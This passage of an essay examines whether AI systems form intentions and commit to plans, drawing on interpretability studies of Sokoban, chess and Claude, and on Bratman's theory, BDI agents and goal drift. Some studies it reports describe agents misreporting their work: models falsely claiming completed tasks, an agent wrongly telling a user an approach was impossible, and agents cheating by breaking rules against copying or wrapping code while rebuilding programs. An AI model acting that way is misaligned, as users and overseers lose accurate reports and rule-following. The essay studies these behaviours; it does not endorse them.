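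A language model could still be extrapolating from text about how a sensible person would react. That matters to a psychiatrist who wants to know whether a machine and a patient share the same process. It matters less for goal-directed control, which requires only that the expected outcome and its present value determine the choice. Extrapolation might be how a language model meets this requirement. A harder test would use outcomes and tools for which the model's training text contains no examples to follow.

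## Looking ahead inside trained networks

Engineers know that a machine looks ahead when they give it a model and a search procedure. A network that learned its behaviour from rewards or examples may also look ahead, or it may rely on thousands of rules of thumb that produce much the same moves. To find out which, researchers have examined the internal workings of networks that play games and write verse.

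### Reading a plan and changing it

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a small language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board, but probes predicted from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

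This shows that the activations contained information about the board, but the model may not have used it. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that decoding information from a network is "merely correlational". For example, the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" should continue with "are", not "is". Even if a probe can tell that the subject is plural, the model may be choosing its verb on some other basis. In one experiment they describe, researchers erased the information about grammatical number from a model's activations, and the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is evidence that it had been using that information.

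Intervention matters even more when the information concerns the system's own future actions. A passenger who knows the way home can predict each turn as well as the driver can, but convincing the driver that the route has changed will change where the car goes, and convincing the passenger won't. A probe that predicts a network's next ten moves may have found information like either person's, but only information that guides the moves, as the driver's does, is anything like an intention.

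Networks sometimes contain information that they fail to act on. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that language models can represent what a user is trying to achieve with a message and still respond only to its literal content. Strengthening the representation made the models act on it.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid and onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there and the level can't be solved. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The network ran its computation three times before each move.

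After a billion training steps, the agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent with a built-in way of simulating the future. It solved about 5% more of the harder levels when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start. An agent that only looked up a stored response to the board would have gained nothing from waiting, because nothing on the board changed.

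Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, namely coping with new situations, learning from little data and making good use of extra time. An agent could meet that definition without representing any future move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. An agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

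Researchers trained an agent with the same design and used probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Other probes predicted where the agent itself would walk. All of these did far better than probes given only the board, so their accuracy did not come simply from solving the puzzle. Across the whole grid, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In some levels, the agent seemed to start with an obvious route, find that it was blocked and replace it with a longer one. The evidence that the agent evaluates routes in this way consists of examples and is weaker than the evidence that the paths influence what it does.

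To test that influence, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They then added a pattern meaning "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and a pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. When they added these patterns in the network's last layer, the agent walked the long route and still solved the level in 98.8% of cases. It pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of cases.

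Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The results for walking varied greatly from one random pattern to another, so disturbing the network at random can sometimes produce a detour, but this explains only a small part of the effect.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the plan in a similar network could be read without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In a channel for "right", a high number at a square means that a box there will later move right. The researchers identified 59 channels that held paths of this kind. Erasing what these carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The difference was not just due to the number of channels,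 since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%.

They also worked out much of how the network builds its plan. Some of its connections extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over. If two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Multiplying the strength of the path-extending connections by 1.4 allowed the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to solve a 40 × 40 level.

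These connections encode where a box ends up after a push, which is part of the information in a model-based agent's transition table. So the network does something quite close to model-based planning, even though its training was model-free. It is the clearest case so far of a network that learned to plan, though Taufeeque and colleagues had the advantage of studying a game in which a plan can be drawn on the board.

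### Later moves in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future positions. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone, with the search switched off. The network takes in one position and gives a probability for each legal move. Even without search, it has a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

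"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved but a smaller version did not, since these were more likely to require looking ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about h4 should affect that choice.

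The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test this one square at a time. They made a small change to the position that altered the network's preferred move but had little effect on the smaller network. Then they used a method called activation patching, running the original position again but replacing the activations for a single square with those from the altered position.

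In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares, which exclude the altered square and the first move's landing square, lowered the log odds by only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. The connection depends on a single attention weight out of about 1.5 million. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that weight to zero was enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe could identify the best third move with 92% accuracy.

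The researchers chose the puzzles to make look-ahead likely, and they do not claim that the network uses it in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this behavior varies a lot with the position.

The network can also look ahead successfully and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played if its computation had ended at each layer. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which it would have played the winning move at a middle layer but did not choose it in the final output. They ran Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as usual, with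 somewhat smaller effects.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. In 97.0% of the puzzles, its separate estimate of who would win favoured the winning move over the one it played. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. When they shifted the activations away from that preference, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

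So a network can represent a future move, and this can make the right first move more likely, without determining which move the network makes. The robot arm that registered an object's new position but still reached for the old one had a similar fault. In both cases, the network is sensitive to what lies ahead, but not enough to override something else it has learned.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

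A language model writes one token at a time, which suggests that it would look for a rhyme only at the end of a line. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by giving their model Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers traced how Claude arrived at the rhyme. As Friedman and Duede (2026) explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, this method replaces parts of the model with simpler parts that imitate the originals but have far fewer active components. These components, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a property of a sentence. "Output features" make a particular output more likely.

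The philosopher Iwan Williams describes the result in *#26 Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast. A feature for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, before Claude had produced any of the second. It made "rabbit" more likely as the last word and also influenced the words leading up to it. The influence on those earlier words is more important because it suggests planning. A line about a carrot might bring rabbits to mind by association, but association alone would not explain why the rest of the sentence led up to that ending.

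The plan covers only half a dozen words, and one couplet is little evidence of how language models write. Outsiders cannot easily repeat such work on the leading models because they have no access to the activations, as *They Infer What You Meant* notes.

### Williams's five properties of intentions

In "Intention-like representations in language models?", Williams asks how closely states like the "rabbit" feature resemble human intentions. The other candidate is the function vector. Given the words "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a language model will probably continue with "down". Researchers have extracted a pattern of activity that seems to represent the task of giving the opposite. When they inserted it while a model was processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare". Williams and Tim Bayne had already suggested in *Chatting with Bots* (2024) that such vectors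 might play part of the role of intentions, because they guide what the model does rather than describe how things are.

Williams takes five properties from the philosophical literature, relying heavily on Michael Bratman for commitment and planning.

| Property of intentions | Function vectors | Output features |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function: the state works to bring about what it represents | Some evidence, with complications | Some evidence, with complications |
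| Distality: it can concern the distant as well as the near future | Fairly good, over a short range | Fairly good, over a short range |
| Abstraction: it can leave the details open | Fairly good | Fairly good |
| Commitment: it settles what to do and resists reconsideration | Weak | Weak |
| Planning: it leads to suitable means and constrains other intentions | Little evidence, as the studies were not about this | Fairly good, with caveats |

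Friedman and Duede report that "distant" here means at least ten tokens later. A person, by contrast, can intend to retire in thirty years. The best evidence of planning is that a feature for producing a rhyme with "it" activated features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it". This is a little like how an intention to go on holiday leads someone to consider particular destinations.

Directive function is complicated partly by history, which also mattered to Butlin's account of goals. On one view, a state has the function of producing an effect only if it exists because it had that effect in the past. A state that now steers a language model's output may have developed only because it helped the model predict other people's text. Later training on the model's own responses could change that, so whether such a state has a directive function may vary between models. It may also vary from moment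 to moment, since a model produces no output while it is processing a prompt, and a function vector active then may only describe the text.

Williams finds that the features resemble intentions least when it comes to commitment. The features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" were active at the same time, and all of them influenced the line. The model's final output is a set of probabilities, from which the system draws a word at random. If Claude wrote the line ten times, it might end seven versions with "rabbit" and the rest with other words. Someone can want to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand, but intending to do both would be irrational. Williams concludes that the features bias the outcome without committing the model to it.

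I would not put much weight on the bias alone, as on Wu's account biasing a selection is what an intention does.

The more serious problem is that the rival words keep their influence. In the Sokoban agent, by contrast, stronger paths suppress the ones they conflict with. The text Claude has already written may also help determine which word it chooses. Once the line contains "a starving", "rabbit" fits much better than "habit", whatever features are active.

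Williams calls the overall result a mixed bag and doubts that the question has a clean yes or no answer, because a state can have some properties of an intention and lack others. "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", by Williams and five colleagues, is more positive. According to its abstract on PhilPeople's page *Iwan Williams*, all three kinds of intention that philosophers have thought necessary for making art may arise in at least some generative models.

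### Whether behaviour should come first

Goldstein and Levinstein draw on existing theories of belief and desire, nearly all of which require both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models clearly have the representations, because the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect what the models produce, support reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. A case that the models have beliefs, desires and intentions must also show that they have dispositions to act.

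The other half is less secure. It requires a model's outputs to be stable enough that they are best explained as promoting some goal. If the aim a model pursues changes with the wording of a request, there may be no goal to find. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models' behaviour in games suggests rich plans of action, but that the evidence is not decisive. The rhyme experiment doesn't help much here, because it shows a plan for one line, not a lasting disposition.

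Friedman and Duede object to the method of listing the properties of a mental state and then looking for an internal state that has them. They argue that different mental states can pass the same test. A barrister may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent, and argue accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance, unlike belief, changes with the practical context, so to tell them apart one has to vary the context and see what the barrister, or the model, does.

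They make a similar point about commitment. People often carry out a plan in a way that keeps a fallback open, for example by booking a restaurant near another good one. The fallback influences what they do, but they are still committed to the original plan. So the influence of a second rhyme on Claude's line need not count against commitment. Friedman and Duede, borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, note that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. They would rather begin by observing models across many conversations, with different training, prompts, tools and histories.

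This is a good objection to drawing conclusions about intention from one couplet. It has less force against the Sokoban research, which began with the behavioural observation that extra thinking time improved play and then tested interventions over whole levels. Behaviour can also mislead. Anyone who watched only the chess network's moves would think it had not found the winning line in those 8,648 puzzles.

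### What interventions can settle

Intervention experiments can settle whether a network uses a representation of its future actions or merely contains one. They have largely settled this for the Sokoban agents, and they have settled it for the chess network in a selected set of positions.

Suppressing features inside the model could also help with the dispute about fallbacks. Researchers could suppress the "rabbit" feature halfway through Claude's line. If "habit" is a fallback, the remaining words should change to prepare for it. They could then leave "rabbit" alone and suppress "habit" from the start. If the line comes out the same, "habit" had little influence on it. Repeating this with many first lines and instructions would partly meet Friedman and Duede's demand for varied contexts, and would show whether the model's plans are as stable as Goldstein and Levinstein require.

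Interventions cannot settle whether a state needs the right history to have a directive function, because two systems with different histories, like Butlin's trained network and its copy, could respond identically to every intervention. Experiments also cannot determine how completely a state must exclude its rivals to count as an intention. If "habit" retained a tenth of the influence of "rabbit", Williams and his critics could agree on that figure and still disagree about whether Claude had formed an intention.

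## Committing to a plan and dropping it

Someone who has decided to spend the first week of July in Denmark stops comparing it with Thailand. They look up flights, turn down a wedding invitation for the same week, and don't reconsider whenever they see a picture of a beach. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that intentions, unlike even the strongest desires, have these effects.

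### Bratman's planning theory

While the person is still choosing, their wish to see Denmark is one consideration among several. Once they intend to go, the matter is settled, and when July comes they will leave unless something intervenes. Until then, they have to work out how to get there. The intention also rules out conflicting options, so they decline the wedding that clashes with the trip without weighing how much they would enjoy it. Finally, they would not reconsider the trip because of a passing mood, though news of an airline strike might make them think again.

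Bratman thought that people need intentions because they have little time to think and a lot to coordinate. An agent with unlimited time could work out the best thing to do at every moment, but people have to decide some things in advance and treat them as fixed, which also lets others rely on them. Their plans are partial and leave details, such as which hotel to book, for later. For this to work, intentions have to meet two requirements that desires don't: they must be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs, and the person must settle on means in time to carry them out.

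Some philosophers think that beliefs and desires can explain all this. In 1973 Robert Audi proposed that, roughly, to intend something is to want it more than any alternative and to expect to do it. On this view, the traveller looks up flights because they want to get to Denmark, and declines the wedding because they expect to be away. The view needs no separate state of intention, but it has trouble with ties. Suppose two routes to the airport are equally good and the traveller picks the northern one. They don't want to take it any more than the southern one, yet they now plan to buy petrol on the way north. A defender can say that picking a route creates a new desire, perhaps not to waste effort on choosing again. But a desire that appears when someone decides, rules out its rivals and stays until there is reason to drop it is effectively an intention, and R1, the robot arm that wavered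 between two bricks, had no such state.

Bratman thought that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. In his best-known example, someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each, knowing that the games are linked so that nobody can hit both. If the player hits one target, they do so intentionally. But they can't have intended to hit it, because by the same reasoning they would have intended to hit the other too, and those intentions would be inconsistent. So a machine that pursues two incompatible outcomes in parallel, as Claude perhaps did with "rabbit" and "habit", may not intend either one, but that doesn't show that the result was unintentional.

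### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque expressed part of this theory in formal logic in their 1990 paper "Intention Is Choice with Commitment". They begin with a household robot called Willie. A customer asks Willie for a beer, and it agrees but brings nothing, because it has decided to do something else. After a refit, Willie brings a beer even though the customer has said not to bother. After another refit, it fetches the last bottle, smashes it and leaves, explaining that it only had to keep its commitment until the goal became impossible.

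Their central definition is of a persistent goal:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

Here x is the agent and p is the outcome, such as the customer having a beer. LATER p means that p is false now but will be true later, and □¬p means that p will never be true. BEFORE(a, b) means that if b ever comes about, a comes about first. So an agent has p as a persistent goal if it has chosen that p will come about, believes that p is not yet true, and will not give up the goal before it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

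The first Willie violates the last condition. Cohen and Levesque deal with the second Willie by adding a reason q, such as the customer's wanting a beer, and letting the agent drop the goal once it believes that q no longer holds. They deal with the third through consistency. In their logic, all of an agent's goals must come true together in the futures it has chosen, so while Willie has the goal of delivering the beer, it can't also choose something that it believes will make delivery impossible.

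An agent then intends to do something if it has a persistent goal of doing it right after believing that it is about to. Someone who trips and hits the light switch has therefore not carried out an intention to turn on the light. The definition also separates what people intend from what they expect. A dental patient may expect a filling to hurt, but on learning that it won't, they don't try to make it hurt.

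A robot that never looks in the fridge can satisfy the definition forever, because it never comes to believe that the beer has run out. The logic specifies what an agent may do given its beliefs, but not how often it should check them.

### The belief-desire-intention loop

Engineers built programs around the same ideas, which they called belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Details vary, but a delivery robot of this kind would repeat roughly these steps:

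1. It updates its beliefs from sensors and messages. Corridor B is closed, and someone on the third floor wants a parcel collected.
2. It generates options from its beliefs and desires, the latter being the tasks it has and their importance. It could go by corridor A, collect the parcel or recharge.
3. It filters the options against its current intentions. It intends to reach the laboratory by noon, and collecting the parcel would make it late, so that option drops out. Corridor A stays in, as a means of getting to the laboratory. Most designs also let some options override the filter, such as responding to a fire alarm.
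4. It acts, usually by carrying out one step of its plan.
5. It decides whether to reconsider. It removes any intention that it has achieved or believes impossible, and then either continues with the plan or deliberates again.

Calling the three lists "beliefs", "desires" and "intentions" proves nothing, but the third list does play much of the role that Bratman describes. If someone deleted "reach the laboratory by noon" from it, the robot would start considering the parcel. It is harder to say how the robot should take the fifth step. Ideally it would deliberate only when doing so would change its mind, but it can't know this in advance.

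### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff tested policies for committing to a plan and dropping it. They used a simplified version of the simulated grid first described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). Holes appeared on the grid and vanished after a while, and the agent earned a hole's points by reaching it before it vanished.

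They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long the agent took to plan, and how many steps of a plan it carried out before reconsidering. A cautious agent reconsidered after every step, and a bold one reconsidered only after finishing its plan. They measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the total value of all the holes that had appeared, so an agent that reached every hole would have an effectiveness of 1.

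Suppose a hole is ten moves away, each move takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 12 units. The cautious agent plans before each move and needs 30. If the hole lasts for 20 units, only the bold agent scores. But if the hole vanishes after three units, the bold agent keeps walking to an empty square, while the cautious agent soon turns to another hole.

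In the experiments, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, while cautious agents did better when it changed fast. Bold agents wasted less time on planning, but cautious agents noticed lost targets and new opportunities. Agents could also combine these advantages by keeping to a plan but reconsidering if their target disappeared.

This supports Bratman's explanation of why commitment is useful, since a cautious agent would lose nothing if planning took no time. But it covers only part of his theory. People often keep a plan because someone is waiting for them, and nobody in the Tileworld relies on the agent to be at a particular hole.

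### The challenge from reinforcement learning

*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that reinforcement learning undermines two claims it attributes to Bratman: that forming an intention comes before planning and ends deliberation, and that it prompts a switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means. The abstract proposes instead that planning is the simulation of "outcomes from future decisions using a model of the environment".

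A model-based agent choosing a holiday simulates taking the train to Denmark, flying to Thailand and so on, and computes the value of each sequence. The agent deliberates by planning, so an intention can't come before planning and can at best arise at the same time. The agent also selects the end and the means together, because each simulated sequence contains both. This applies at any level of detail, from getting a drink to choosing the angle of the arm. The evidence in the abstract is people's first choices in experiments like Daw's two-step task.

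Bratman's claim is about what happens after people settle on an end. An intention to go to Denmark ends deliberation about *whether* to go, and the planning that follows is about how. Bratman could accept that people often think about means before settling on an end, since many travellers choose Denmark because the train is convenient. The abstract uses "planning" for this earlier thinking, while Bratman uses it mainly for the thinking that a decision makes necessary. Experiments on first choices therefore do not bear on planning in his sense.

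The proposal also doesn't explain how the agent retains the result of a simulation once it ends. Without some way to do so, the agent must simulate again at every step, which makes it a very cautious agent in Kinny and Georgeff's sense. Reinforcement learning already has a device for avoiding this, the "option", which the abstract mentions. An option is a policy for a stretch of behaviour, such as walking to the door, together with a rule for when to stop. An agent that picks an option and follows it until the rule applies has settled on a course of action and isn't reconsidering it, which is a small-scale version of what Bratman described. The challenge therefore succeeds against the strict view that agents settle ends first and means second, but it doesn't show that they can do without commitment.

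### Goal drift in language model agents

An ordinary language model agent has no equivalent of the BDI agent's protected list of intentions. Its goal is usually a few sentences at the start of a growing text, and researchers call it goal drift when the agent's behaviour moves away from that goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common form in which a temporary subgoal displaces the original goal, for example when an agent keeps searching for information it has already found.

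Experiments in 2025 found goal drift in several models that managed a simulated stock portfolio. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated them with models from later that year. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, told the agent to maximise profit, while news and messages from colleagues urged it to reduce emissions instead. Drift was measured from 0 to 1, as the share of the money in stocks that served emissions reduction rather than profit. Over 30 steps, the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models stayed at almost exactly 0.

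The newer models then took over a portfolio from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from its original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Versions that reason before answering resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. In a related test, several models put each new quarter's money into stocks that fit the goal but failed to sell the inherited stocks that didn't.

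A further experiment tested whether models could drop a goal. After the models had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, even though the instruction to do so was gone. This looks like the second Willie's excess of commitment, while adopting another agent's drift looks like a lack of it. But a tendency to continue whatever pattern the earlier text contains would explain both. So an agent that stays on course for 30 steps may be persisting with its goal or only continuing its past behaviour, and telling which requires changing its history or its instructions.

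When the system prompt asked for profit and a user's message asked for lower emissions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Sonnet 4.5 usually did not. Performance on this test was a poor predictor of resistance to drift elsewhere. That makes sense, because the test measures whose instructions a model follows, and an agent that obeys the user from the first step has not abandoned a goal.

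Agents are also bad at giving up when a goal is impossible, which is the other condition for dropping a goal in Cohen and Levesque's definition. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 planning tasks, ten of which had no solution. The models recognised this in under 10% of their attempts at those ten tasks. Some of the models were older, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so current models may well do better.

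Current models still fail many long tasks, but not necessarily because they drift from their plans. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47% of tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 44%. Sonnet 5.5 completed each segment of a task about 88% of the time. At that rate, ordinary mistakes alone would make it fail about 54% of six-segment tasks (1 − 0.88⁶).

### Delayed intentions and promises

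Even an agent that never drifts from its intention has to act on it at the right moment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) observes that a standing intention does not determine when the agent should act on it. Psychologists call the ability to act on a delayed intention prospective memory.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested whether agents carry out tasks when they come due, using a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chose an everyday activity, such as pouring coffee, and decided whether any of its other tasks was due, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment when a slot opened. Some tasks were cancelled or rescheduled, and 74 decoys were added. The score, out of 100, combined how many of the due tasks the agent carried out with how many of its actions were actually due.

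Eight models averaged 60.0 without help and 62.8 when they kept a written to-do list. The list mainly reduced unnecessary actions, from 199 to 134 across all models. The success rate for intentions that had to last from one day to another fell from 44.6% to 37.5%. GPT-5.4 gained one point with a list, while GPT-5.3-Codex lost four. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1 when it could instead set itself periodic reminders to check for changes. These models are no longer the newest, but the results suggest that a model can write down an intention and still fail to act on it. Similarly, *TriggerBench* (2026) found that models given texts of 100,000 tokens could recall nearly everything when asked, but were much worse at acting on it unprompted.

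Some intentions cannot take effect. A chatbot without a scheduling tool can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow", because it won't run again until the user writes. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment. The study sent 293 requests for reminders, follow-ups and similar tasks to four small open models that had no tools. The models made an impossible promise in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have already done something in another 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies and usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted, but it was also the model that graded the replies. The automatic grader was somewhat too strict, but even if it was wrong in every disputed case, the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time.

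Telling the small models that they could not act between messages reduced their failures from 45.9% to 25.0%. When they did have a scheduler, they still made 7.6% of their promises without using it, and telling them how they ran did not help. Bratman holds that nobody can rationally intend what they believe to be impossible, so a model that promises to act tomorrow just after reading that it can't is at best irrational. More likely, the promise is only a polite phrase. A scheduler provides a practical way to tell, because a scheduled task will still exist tomorrow to back the promise.

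### Stated plans and what agents do

Coding agents often write out a plan before they start. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such plans with the logs of real sessions. In the 2,646 sessions that contained both, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their stated steps. The measure is crude because it sorts all steps into six types, such as reading or writing. An agent that planned to read one file but read another would count as having kept to its plan.

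Departing from the plan made no difference to whether the developer later had to change the agent's code, which suggests that many of the departures were sensible. A plan to fix a function is worth dropping when the bug turns out to be elsewhere, and Bratman never held that people should stick to their plans regardless. Identifying a failure of commitment would require showing that the agent had no new reason to change course, but the logs don't record the agent's reasons.

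*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measures how often three open models carried out the steps of a plan in order. Depending on the model and the type of task, they did so in 12% to 68% of runs. They followed longer plans less often. On software repairs, Qwen3.6 kept to 47.9% of its shortest plans and 5.9% of those with eight to ten steps. Some decline is inevitable because longer plans offer more chances to deviate.

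The researchers also had a surrounding program enforce the plan, for instance by giving the model one step at a time. Success rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. Not all of this improvement came from keeping to a plan, because the best method on the household tasks tried several plans and kept the best result. Where the program enforces the order, the commitment is in the program, since it would supply the next step even if the model had dropped the plan.

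### Commitment in the model and commitment in the text

A language model's weights do not change while it works on a task. Only text carries over from one step to the next, such as the instructions, the agent's earlier reasoning and any task list. This text supplies the content of the commitment, but whether that content counts as settled depends on the model's dispositions, since models differ in how they respond to the same text. When GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B were given the same record of a drifting portfolio, only GPT-5.1 returned to the goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) makes a similar distinction between drift that occurs because the intention is missing from the text and drift that occurs because the model has lost track of what the intention was about, even though it is still in the text.

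Researchers can study what the text contributes by removing some of it. When an agent's history grows too long, the surrounding program replaces older parts with something shorter, which developers call compaction. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, examined a session in which compaction changed what an agent did. A user wanted to know why text copied from a terminal program came out with broken lines. The agent, which ran on Qwen3.8-27B, decided in its reasoning to modify that program's own copy function. The history was compacted before the agent had written any code. Afterwards, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible.

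Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before that point and varied what the agent could still read.

| What remained of the history | Runs that kept to the decision |
|---|---|
| Everything | 15 of 15 |
| All messages, a list of tool calls, and a way to search the full history | 24 of 35 |
| The same, but without access to earlier reasoning | 40 of 70 |
| A summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
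| A digest of mostly recent steps | 12 of 35 |

The agents in the third row could not look up the decision, because it appeared only in the reasoning. They had to infer it from what they had said and done, as someone who finds flour and eggs on the kitchen table might realise they were about to bake. Agents that recognised their earlier intention before returning to the code mostly kept to it, while those that had to work out a solution again often did not. So the agents that kept to the decision had usually not done so by deliberating again and reaching the same answer.

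The researchers also let a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, continue the session. It kept to Qwen's decision in 14 of 20 runs with the fuller record and in none with a summary, because every summary described the work as a finished investigation that had found no solution. A system can evidently take on another system's commitment if the record is good enough. However, these results come from a single session, and Woolford and Suzuki designed the method that did best.

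Summaries seem to preserve goals better than restrictions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping the original. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and the tenth about two. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. In real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of users' requests for features but 36.8% of their instructions about what not to touch. An agent can rediscover the features from its half-finished files, but those files don't record what to leave alone.

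The agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not explain why they cheated. The loss would also be hard to notice from the scores, which mainly measured whether the program worked. For this reason, compacting earlier or later made little difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In Bratman's terms, an agent that has lost the rules still has its end and can still find means to it, but it has lost part of the filter that would have excluded some of those means.

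## Guiding an action while it unfolds

A machine can keep to its plan and still reach the planned result by accident. Donald Davidson raised this problem for his own causal theory of action in 1973, with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hold loosens, and the other man falls.

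The climber's want and belief together favoured letting go, and they caused his hand to open. But he didn't drop his companion on purpose, and arguably he didn't act at all, any more than someone who blushes does. For an action to be intentional, the right cause must also work in the right way, and here it worked through a deviant causal chain.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this basic deviance, because the chain goes wrong between the climber's thoughts and his movement. In consequential deviance, the chain goes wrong after the movement, as in another of Davidson's examples. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the victim. The man intentionally fired the gun but did not intentionally kill the victim.

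Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what "the right way" is. Keil defends this pessimism in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci proposes giving up causal theories and starting from control.

A robot can have the same problem. Suppose a robot arm is holding a cracked flask above a waste bin, and its program stores the goal "flask in the bin". Storing a new goal starts the planner, which draws so much power that the gripper's motor cuts out. The fingers open and the flask drops into the bin before the planner has produced any commands. The goal caused the outcome it represents, and an onlooker would see nothing wrong.

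Changing the stored goal would expose the fault, because the flask would have landed in the bin even if the goal had been "flask on the shelf". The philosopher John Bishop made it a condition of control that a different intention must lead to correspondingly different behaviour. Removing the goal altogether would not expose the fault, because the planner would not have started and the robot would still be holding the flask.

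Bishop's condition has trouble with all-or-nothing abilities. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, discusses Erasmus Mayr's example of a man who can wiggle his ears, but only in one way. Another man can't wiggle his, but once, his intention to do so makes them wiggle by accident. Neither man's ears would have moved without his intention, and there are no finer variations to test. An electromagnet that can only let go of what it is holding raises the same difficulty.

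### Frankfurt's spider

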